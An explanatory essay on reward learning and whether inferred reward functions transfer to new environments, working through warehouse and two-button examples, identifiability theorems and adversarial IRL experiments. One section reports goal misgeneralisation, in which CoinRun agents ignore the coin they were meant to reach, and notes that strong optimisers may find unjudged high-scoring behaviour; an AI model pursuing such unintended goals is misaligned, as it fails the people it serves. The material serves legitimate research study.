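# Whether learned reward functions transfer to larger or changed environments, and how one-shot and meta reinforcement learning might help

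## Inferring a reward function and using it elsewhere

Reward learning infers a reward function, a rule that scores an agent's behaviour, from what people do or prefer, and then uses it to train or steer the agent. People usually supply this evidence in one setting, and the agent often has to work in another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service robot that must do the same job under different building layouts, movement limits and safety conditions, and reports that rewards learned in a single environment frequently fail in a new one. One proposed remedy is meta inverse reinforcement learning, which uses earlier tasks to learn what rewards tend to look like, so that it can infer the reward for a new task from little data, or in the one-shot case from a single demonstration. The idea comes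 from meta reinforcement learning, where an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

### The basic terms

For example, a delivery robot might work on a small warehouse floor marked out in squares. The loading dock is three squares east of the robot's starting point, a puddle covers the last square before the dock, and a wall runs along the south side. The squares are the *states*, and the moves north, south, east and west are the *actions*. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. On a dry floor, a move east always takes the robot one square east, but in other problems moves can fail. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) includes tests on a grid where every move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. States, actions and dynamics together make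 up the *environment*.

A *reward function* scores states, actions or transitions. Suppose that reaching the dock earns 10 points and ends the task, that driving into the puddle costs 4, and that nothing else counts. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either outright or with some probability. To compare policies we need one number per journey, the *return*, which adds up the rewards and gives less weight to later ones by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

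G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the straight route through the puddle returns 0 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.5. A detour one row to the north takes five moves instead of three but returns 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, so the best policy takes the detour. The environment, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy in such a process, usually by trial and error.

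### Two ways to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. The learner watches a demonstrator drive round the puddle and looks for a reward function that would make the detour sensible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for demonstrators who behave optimally, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and a learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no good way to account for a driver who goes round the puddle nine times and through it once.

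The maximum-entropy model deals with such inconsistency by making good behaviour likely instead of certain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each route by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over routes would match the average counts in the demonstrations. They choose the one that commits itself to nothing further, and it has a simple form when the dynamics are deterministic:

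P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

Here R is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward. With the discounted returns from the warehouse, the formula implies that the demonstrator should take the detour about eight times as often as the puddle route, since exp(6.56 − 4.5) is roughly 7.9. Learning adjusts the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. At that point the model's expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's average counts. With random dynamics the exact calculation is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies in the transition probabilities.

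The other main source of evidence is comparison. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, which is often possible where a demonstration is not. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a neural network that assigned a reward to every step. They linked rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

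P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give even odds, and the 2.06-point gap between the two warehouse routes gives the detour an 89% chance of being chosen. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap in points to predict how often one player beats another. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. With about an hour of such feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. The Bradley-Terry model has since become the standard basis for the reward models that developers use to train language models, according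 to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The two formulas look alike because both fit the scheme in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020), in which a person picks from a set of options with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. The set has two options in a comparison, while in a demonstration it includes every behaviour the person could have shown. Larian and colleagues examined the effects of this difference on a small test problem. When they allowed five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the candidate rewards most, because a single demonstration ranks one route above all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them further, since a person can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones that no competent demonstrator would show.

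### Why a reward might travel better than a policy

An engineer who only wants the robot to behave like its demonstrator can copy the policy directly, a method known as behavioural cloning. The case for inferring a reward function instead starts from a claim by Ng and Russell, which Abbeel and Ng repeated four years later, that a reward function captures a task better than a policy does because it is more compact, more robust to change and easier to transfer to new settings. Abbeel and Ng described this as a presupposition on which the whole of reinforcement learning rests, rather than as a result.

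In the paper's test problem, a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the reward is much more succinct than a policy. A policy has to specify what to do in each of the 16,384 squares, while the reward needs only 64 weights, one for each large block of squares, and most of the weights are zero.

The argument for transferring a reward rather than a policy is that a policy has the old dynamics built into it. Suppose the warehouse staff put a shelf across the middle of the northern detour. A robot with a cloned policy still turns east where the demonstrator did and drives into the shelf. A robot that has the reward and a map of the new floor can plan again. It finds a seven-move route further north and takes it because its return of 5.31 beats the 4.5 for the puddle, even though nobody demonstrated that route. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case for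 subtler changes. A little more noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward needs no revision. If the new environment has some additional states, they expect that the reward will only need extending to cover them, whereas the policy may have to be discarded. The argument assumes that the agent can learn or look up how the new environment works.

Taxi data give the idea some early empirical support. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, on a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They assumed that drivers weigh speed, road type and turns the same way whatever their destination, so they fitted one set of weights to trips with many different destinations. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model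 that picked the fastest route. Memorised turns would have been little help in predicting routes to unfamiliar destinations. Still, this is a mild kind of transfer, because the new destinations were on the same road network.

Good performance in the original environment is much weaker evidence than it appears that a learned reward function will transfer. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm's policy will do nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward. The proof relies on matching feature counts, because two policies that collect the same features on average earn the same return under any weighting of those features. The algorithm can therefore succeed with the wrong weights, and Abbeel and Ng say it may never recover the right ones. The feature counts are specific to one environment, so the guarantee does not extend to another.

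### Why alignment researchers want learned rewards

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their users intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) favour learning a reward function because it separates learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. The user doesn't have to comment on every action or work out which earlier actions led to a good result. If something goes wrong, engineers can check whether the fault lies in the reward or in the policy. They can also use the same setup with a more capable agent when one becomes available. All this depends on the authors' stated assumption that, for many tasks, it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

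*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that a system needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent wholly new strategies, because imitation and similar methods limit it to what people already know how to do. For example, a chess program that imitates strong human players might combine their best play and end up only slightly better than any of them.

Both arguments make transfer more important, because they favour using rewards in exactly the cases where the agent will do things nobody has demonstrated. Leike and colleagues' design offers some protection, because the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains, so the reward can be updated to account for new behaviour. Engineers lose that protection if they freeze the reward and use it in another environment.

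### What counts as transfer

Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number is a poor test. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and leaves the best policy as it was, while a small error in one important place can change the policy completely. Counting the states in which two policies differ is not much better, as Arora and Doshi point out, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. The usual measure is instead *regret*, the true return that the agent loses by optimising the learned reward:

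regret = (best achievable true return in the target) − (true return in the target of the policy that is best for the learned reward)

The *source* is the environment where the agent learned the reward, and the *target* is the one where the agent uses it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines a reward as ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most ε under every member of the set. A claim that a reward transfers is therefore incomplete without a tolerance and a range of targets.

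In the warehouse, an incorrect reward function can cause no regret until the layout changes. Suppose the robot infers a puddle penalty of 2 when the true penalty is 4. On the original floor it values the puddle route at 6.3 and the detour at 6.56, so it takes the detour, as the demonstrator did, and the regret is zero. Once the shelf is in place, the detour is worth only 5.31, so the robot drives through the puddle. Its true return is 4.5, whereas the detour would have returned 5.31, so the regret is 0.81. Calculating regret requires knowing the true reward, which is why most experiments on transfer use artificial tasks whose reward the researchers wrote themselves.

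Source and target can differ in several ways, and each puts a different strain on the reward.

| Change | On the warehouse floor | Strain on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| New dynamics | Wheels slip, and three moves in ten go astray | Squares beside the puddle become risky, so the exact penalty matters more |
| New layout | A shelf blocks the short detour | The robot faces trade-offs that the demonstrator never faced |
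| More states | The floor grows from a dozen squares to thousands | The reward must score places that no demonstration visited |
| Longer tasks | Fifty deliveries in a row instead of one | Small errors in the scores can add up |
| New kinds of object | Forklifts, or a spill of acid | Nothing in the data fixes the right score |
| Stronger optimiser | A better planner searches far more routes | The planner may find high-scoring behaviour that nobody has judged |

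The rows overlap. A new shelf on the same squares is formally a change of dynamics, since a move that used to succeed now fails. Arora and Doshi's hope of simply extending the reward is most doubtful when the new environment has more states or new kinds of object. If the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, no guarantee is possible, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and the scores in the new states will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's default assumptions. A stronger optimiser can cause trouble even if the environment stays the same, because of a mismatch noted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023): training fits the reward to people's comparisons of behaviour, but the agent then uses it to search for new behaviour.

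### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing in a new environment even if its reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximising some other reward. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

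The two faults respond differently to further training. When Langosco and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. If the reward is incorrect, more training only makes the agent better at the wrong task. The same game could easily produce an incorrect reward. If someone had inferred a reward by watching skilled play in the original levels, "reach the right-hand end" would have fitted the evidence as well as "reach the coin". A new agent rewarded for reaching the right-hand end would keep missing coins, however varied its levels were.

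## Why behaviour in one environment does not settle the reward

As in the CoinRun example, more than one reward function usually fits the data equally well. All the functions that do so are called the *feasible rewards*. There are usually infinitely many of them, even if the learner has unlimited demonstrations and knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses actions. An algorithm that returns a single reward must therefore select it using something other than the data. This is harmless if every feasible reward leads to good behaviour in the target environment, but rewards that fit the source data equally well can lead to completely different behaviour in the target.

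Economists met the same difficulty earlier. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's decisions shift when a government changes the rules they face. Forecasting behaviour under new rules requires the reward people actually face, not just any reward that matches their old behaviour.

### Changes that leave behaviour as it was

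One way to describe the feasible set is to start with a reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour and find which changes to it would leave that behaviour the same. Adding the same number to every reward makes no difference in a task that never ends, because every policy collects the extra points forever, but it may make a large difference in a task that can end. If the warehouse robot earned 2 extra points per move, the detour to the dock would return about 14.8, but driving in circles forever would return 20.

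Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not harm transfer. A learner cannot infer this scale from perfect demonstrations, but it can from imperfect choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, doubling every reward in the warehouse would raise the probability of choosing the detour over the puddle from 89% to 98%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* concludes that, with unlimited data, a judge who makes mistakes in this regular way gives the learner more information than a judge who makes none. The learner must know in advance how erratic the judge is, because doubling both the rewards and the judge's noise would leave every choice as likely as before.

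*Potential shaping* is less obvious and matters more. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms cancel in pairs:

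(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy that begins at s₀ loses the same amount, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds whatever the dynamics. Engineers use shaping to give an agent hints during training. The cancellation requires that states that end the task have a potential of zero, and that the shaping term use the same discount factor as the agent. Adding a constant in a never-ending task is a special case in which every state has the same potential.

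Reward can also be moved between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. This is called *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. Suppose a move past the puddle has a 25% chance of ending in a skid, and the true reward is −4 for a skid and 0 for a clean move. The average reward is then −1. A reward of −1 for either outcome has the same average, and so does a reward of 1 for a clean move and −7 for a skid. A demonstrator who weighs up averages would behave identically under all three. On a floor where half of such moves end in a skid, the averages become −2, −1 and −3, so the three rewards are no longer equivalent. An outcome that never happens contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can be any number.

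Behaviour also leaves the reward unconstrained in states that the demonstrator can never reach. If a storeroom is locked, nothing the demonstrator does on the warehouse floor shows what the robot should do inside it.

### How much a demonstrator reveals

A perfect demonstrator leaves the most room for error about the reward. The learner sees which action is best, but not how much worse the others are. Cao and colleagues mention two extreme rewards that fit such behaviour. One is constant, so every action is optimal. The other gives a positive reward to each action the demonstrator takes and zero to any other. This second reward only restates the demonstrator's policy, so it would transfer no better than the policy does.

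A demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about the reward. The usual model is an *entropy-regularised* demonstrator, who maximises return plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping choices random. This is a version of the maximum-entropy model that also applies when the dynamics are random.

Cao and colleagues worked out the feasible set for this demonstrator exactly. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

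R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. Every feasible reward has this form for some choice of v. The number v(s) is the total, bonus included, that the demonstrator expects to collect from state s onwards. Behaviour reveals nothing about it, because each choice reflects the immediate reward and the prospects of the next state added together.

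A simple count gives the same answer. On a floor with 12 squares and 4 moves per square, a reward function consists of 48 numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies 3 independent probabilities per square, because the four must add up to one, for a total of 36. That leaves 12 numbers undetermined, which are the values of v, one for each square. Changing them amounts to potential shaping, so behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

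Cao and colleagues considered rewards that depend on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* also allows the reward to depend on the next state, in which case behaviour cannot rule out redistribution either. If the learner sees sample journeys rather than the policy itself, rewards in unreachable states are also undetermined. These proofs cover environments with finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous environments, where states might be positions and speeds. Behaviour there determines the reward up to shaping and changes in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of meeting.

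The choice among feasible rewards does not matter as long as the reward is used only in the source environment. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all the policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Any feasible reward learned from a noisy demonstrator is therefore enough to rank all the policies in the source environment correctly, including which one is best.

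### Swapping two buttons

A very small environment shows what can go wrong in other environments. At the start, an agent can press the Right button to enter room R or the Left button to enter room L. Any action in either room ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 in R or 0 in L. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9 for pressing Right and 0 for pressing Left.

Now shape this reward, using as each state's potential the best return available from it. That is 1 in room R, 0 in room L, 0.9 at the start and 0 once the episode is over. The shaped rewards are:

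- Right: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- Left: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9
- any action in R: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0
- any action in L: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

A learner could return this reward, and it would work perfectly in the original environment because Right still beats Left by 0.9, as it does under the true reward. But it gives no point for reaching room R and only penalises pressing the Left button.

Suppose an electrician then swaps the wires, so that Right leads to L and Left leads to R. The learned reward still assigns 0 to Right and −0.9 to Left, so an agent that optimises it presses Right. It arrives in room L and earns nothing, when it could have earned 0.9. The regret is 0.9, the largest possible in this environment.

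The same thing would have happened with noisy demonstrations. If λ is 1 and each room offers a single action, an entropy-regularised demonstrator presses Right about 71% of the time. Setting v to zero everywhere, the simplest choice in Cao and colleagues' formula, makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability: −0.34 for Right, −1.24 for Left and 0 in both rooms. The gap between Right and Left is still 0.9, so the agent still presses Right after the swap.

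The proof that shaping is safe under any dynamics applies to a reward that depends on the next state the agent actually reaches. The list above instead assigns each shaped reward to a button, based on where that button led under the old wiring, so the proof does not cover it. The same numbers can be assigned by destination, with 0 for going from the start to R and −0.9 for going from the start to L, whichever button the agent presses. The reward then still works after the swap, as the returns for each button show.

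| Reward | Right, at home | Left, at home | Right, after the swap | Left, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped, stored by button | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shaped, stored by next state | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

Storing rewards by next state does not solve the learner's problem, because the data contain no evidence about which values are correct. In the home environment, the action Right never led to room L, so any reward for that transition would have fitted the data.

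Pressing Right after the swap would not always be a mistake, though. Perhaps the Left button gives a small electric shock, worth −0.9 points, and the demonstrator does not care about the rooms. This person would have behaved the same way before the swap, and would want the agent to keep pressing Right after it. The demonstrations fit this person as well as they fit someone who wants to reach room R, but the two would want the agent to press different buttons after the swap.

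### The general results

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the problem extends beyond the button example. Its theorem on changed dynamics assumes that the source and target differ in what at least one action does in at least one state, and that the learner may return any reward that fits the evidence. It also assumes that moving reward between an action's possible next states, while keeping the average constant, would not change the evidence. Under these conditions, some reward that fits the evidence has the wrong best policies in the target. The assumption about the evidence holds for perfect demonstrators, the usual models of noisy ones, and anything else that depends on the reward only through expected returns.

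They also measure how far apart the feasible rewards can be, on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies in the target alike, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. The feasible set spans the full distance of 1 for every true reward and any change in dynamics, however slight.

The skidding robot illustrates the last point. Suppose the chance of a skid rises from 25% in the original environment to 26% in the new one. A reward of −251 for a clean move and 749 for a skid averages −1 in the original environment, as the true reward does, so it fits the data perfectly. In the new environment it averages 9, so the robot will seek out a move it should avoid. Because the learner can choose larger numbers that still average −1 in the original environment, any difference in the odds, however small, can produce a difference in reward of any size.

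Comparisons can avoid the limit that the theorem places on demonstrations. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, noisy comparisons between clips of every length and starting point would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. A person could then compare a skid directly with a clean move, and the reward would remain correct if the only change were that skids became more frequent. It would still be arbitrary for transitions that never occurred in the original environment, such as Right leading to room L. The result also assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, not by what seems likely to happen next.

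Skalse and Abate reach an equally negative conclusion for a changed discount factor. They assume only that shaping leaves the evidence unchanged and that the agent's actions affect what happens next in at least one state. The conclusion follows because shaping terms cancel only under the discount factor used to create them. In the two-button example with its original wiring, giving room R a potential of 20 and every other state a potential of zero produces a shaped reward of 18 for pressing Right, −19 for acting in room R and 0 for everything else. At a discount factor of 0.9, pressing Right returns 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.9, which matches the true return. At 0.99 it returns −0.81, so the agent presses Left and loses 0.99 points of true return.

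A learned reward transfers much more easily when only the starting state changes. From any given start, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and redistribution does not change expected returns at all. If two rewards rank policies the same way from one distribution of starting states, they rank them the same way from every other distribution. A warehouse robot that begins its shift at a different square can therefore keep its learned reward. But Skalse and Abate assume that every state was reachable in the source environment, so the guarantee would not cover a robot that starts inside a storeroom that was locked there.

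### How much weight to give the worst case

These theorems prove that a bad feasible reward exists, but not that a learning algorithm will return it or that transfer usually fails. The shaped reward that failed when the wires were swapped would still have worked if the discount factor had changed to 0.99 instead, since Right would still have scored 0 and Left −0.9. The reward that failed under the new discount factor needed a bonus of 18 and a penalty of 19 in a task where the most anyone can earn is 1 point.

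The size of the change matters for the same reason. A rise of one percentage point in the risk of skidding misled the learner only because it had inferred that a skid was worth 1,000 points more than a clean move. Few practical algorithms would return such a reward, since most penalise large values or limit their range. If the rewards for the two outcomes can differ by at most 10 points, the same rise in risk changes the average reward by at most 0.1 points. The swapped buttons are more worrying, because the learned reward there was small and simple. The theorems apply to slight and drastic changes alike, but a designer has much more reason to worry about drastic ones.

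The proofs show that collecting more data of the same kind would not settle the reward, because they already assume the learner has unlimited demonstrations and a perfect model of how the demonstrator behaves. Real learners have neither, and a wrong model of the demonstrator adds further errors.

### Premises that a remedy could drop

The negative results depend on four conditions, and each suggests a way to avoid them. The most direct way is to restrict which rewards are allowed. If rewards depend only on the state and action, they can't be redistributed across next states, so Skalse and Abate's theorem on changed dynamics no longer applies. Shaping can still prevent transfer, because the reward that failed after the swap depended only on the state and action. A stricter rule would allow rewards to depend only on the state, but this would exclude a penalty for pressing a button.

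Such a restriction has to be true of the demonstrator as well as built into the learner. Skalse and Abate prove that a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards, such as always taking the simplest, cannot by itself provide a guarantee. In the button example, the person who wants room R and the person who dislikes the Left button produce identical data, so any fixed rule returns the same reward for both, and that reward is wrong for one of them. An assumption about the true reward alone does not help either, because for every true reward there is a bad feasible one that the learner might return.

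A designer could also collect evidence from more than one environment. After the swap, the person who wants room R would press Left, and the person who dislikes the Left button would keep pressing Right, so watching the demonstrator again would show which of the two they are. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if their dynamics differ in the right way. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, adding a different kind of feedback in the same environment tends to be less useful, because most kinds have the same ambiguities.

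The theorems also treat all rewards as equally worth considering, while people usually have some idea of what others want. Skalse and Abate sketch how such a prior could help. If the true reward probably belongs to some limited set, and the learner considers that set first, a guarantee for the set holds with high probability for the true reward. They suggest favouring simple rewards, or rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Neither preference would identify the reward in the button example, since "1 point in room R" and "minus 0.9 for pressing Left" are about equally simple. A useful prior would have to reflect that people generally care more about where they end up than about which button they press, and a learner might get that from earlier tasks.

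Finally, a designer can accept some regret. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that exact transfer to every small variation on some set of dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant, which behaviour in one environment does not provide. But they also prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator can transfer to nearby dynamics within a stated error. The button example is similar if the swap is only partial, so that a fault sometimes sends the agent to the wrong room, whichever button it presses. If this happens on at most half of the presses, Right is still the best choice and the learned reward causes no regret. The regret is 0.18 if it happens on 60% of presses, and rises to 0.9 if it happens on all of them.

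## Transfer from a single environment

Demonstrations from a single environment don't fully determine the reward, so an assumption is needed to fill in the rest. The most common assumption is that the demonstrator cares only about which states they are in, not which actions they take. The warehouse robot's reward is then one number per square, so a floor of 12 squares has 12 unknowns, while the demonstrator's policy still provides 36 independent probabilities.

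### Why a state-only reward is easier to recover

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If the true reward and the learned one both depend only on the present state s, the amount added cannot depend on the next state s′, so the potential Φ must be the same at every state the agent can reach in one step from s. If the robot can step from one square to either A or B, then A and B have the same potential. If it can step from another square to either B or C, then C has that potential too. When such links join all the states, Φ is a constant, and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the requirement that all states be linked in this way *decomposability*.

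*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an ordinary grid can fail to meet this condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard and the robot must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it can reach only black squares from a white one, so no link joins the two colours. A learner could add a bonus of 1 point to every black square without affecting behaviour, because every route alternates between the colours. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth about 5.26 points from a black square, whatever the robot does. But if the target environment lets the robot stand still, staying on a black square earns 10 points, which may be more than the real task offers. A "stay" action in the source environment would link the colours and prevent this, as would a wall that the robot can bump into without moving.

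When the dynamics are random, links between states are not enough to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues give the example of an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. Every state is linked to every other, but the demonstrator never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about the reward. Their exact condition for recovering the reward, up to a constant, is that the actions differ enough in their effects. If, in each state, a potential has the same average over next states for every action, that potential must be constant. With deterministic dynamics, this condition reduces to decomposability.

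The condition fails when the environment contains anything the agent cannot influence, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives a negative result for such variables. For example, if the warehouse lights run on a timer, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether the demonstrator prefers them on or off. A wrong guess does no harm in that warehouse, but it could lead the robot to set the lights wrongly in a building where it can reach the switch.

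### Tasks where the assumption is false

A state-only reward cannot distinguish between two ways of reaching the same state, but many people care about the actions taken to get there. A courier may want to save effort, or to put a parcel down instead of dropping it. A manager may want the stockroom open but object to a robot that forces the lock.

It is sometimes possible to detect this mistake from the data. Cao and colleagues derive a set of equations that has a solution only if some state-only reward fits the demonstrator's policy. For example, if two actions always have the same consequences, a state-only reward implies that a noisy demonstrator will choose them equally often. If a courier nearly always picks one of them, the courier's reward must depend on more than the state. When no state-only reward fits, they suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on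 actions small.

However, passing the test proves little. In the two-button example, the person who dislikes the Left button passes it, because their choices also fit a preference for room R.

A designer could try to avoid the restriction by including the last action in the state, so that the reward could penalise "in room L, having pressed Left". But this brings back the ambiguity, because the learner cannot determine whether the penalty is for the room or the button. After the swap, the agent would also encounter a state that no demonstration included, "in room L, having pressed Right".

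### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

Fu and colleagues wanted to learn state-only rewards in tasks too large for exact calculation, where the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the demonstrator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

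Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking the action, which is known, so the discriminator only has to learn the function f. Suppose the demonstrator presses Right 71% of the time and the learner 50%. Given equal numbers of steps from each, the probability that a press of Right came from the demonstrator is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.5), or about 59%. The discriminator outputs this probability when f is log 0.71, or −0.34.

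In each round of training, the policy acts in the source environment, the discriminator learns to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's, and the policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). This reward simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as an entropy-regularised demonstrator would. If training succeeds, the two sets of steps become indistinguishable, D is one half everywhere, and f equals the log of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action.

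That makes f good for imitation and bad for transfer. In the button example it would be −0.34 for Right and −1.24 for Left, the same reward that failed when the wires were swapped. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g depends only on the current state, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. After training, the engineer discards h and keeps g as the reward. This can work because, with deterministic dynamics, the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability for an action equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V(s) is the total the demonstrator expects from s onwards. If the states are linked, f can match this everywhere only if g equals r plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant.

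Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. This is a strict form of transfer because it allows no regret. They show that if the true reward depends only on the state and the source environment is decomposable, a state-only reward that fits the demonstrator is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

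They also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must be state-only. This is too strong if the reward may depend on the next state, because a shaped reward written as a function of the next state also keeps the best policy under any dynamics. The converse does hold for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, if the true reward is state-only. For example, if both buttons lead to the same room, any difference in reward between them would change the agent's behaviour for no reason.

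The algorithm's guarantee is narrower, and the *Primer* restates it only for deterministic dynamics. If two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities, a function of s and s′ can't in general match the demonstrator's preference between the actions. The guarantee also requires training to reach the global optimum, which adversarial training may not do. Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments are decomposable, but the *Primer* could not establish whether the standard simulated-robot and Atari benchmarks are.

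The unknown constant can still cause problems in tasks that end, as in the warehouse. The discriminator gets no data from after an episode ends, so it cannot learn a reward for having finished, and many implementations assume that this reward is zero. The *Primer* mentions a simulated hopping robot that looks competent when it receives the same positive reward at every step until the episode ends, because it has to stay upright to keep receiving it. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything about the demonstrator's reward.

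### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. They began with random environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 point for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward, which led to optimal behaviour under new random dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random choice under the new dynamics.

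In the maze test, the agent had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The policy copied from the demonstrations scored −29.9. That policy and the rewards that depended on actions all favoured the old path on the left.

The harder test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. For the target environment, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. Its mean score over five runs was 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the copied policy. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward led to about 41% of that score. This was impressive in 2017, but it falls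 well short of the optimal behaviour that the theorem guarantees under any dynamics.

The restriction also lowered scores when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8 and roughly matched the demonstrator. The gap was much smaller on the three other tasks.

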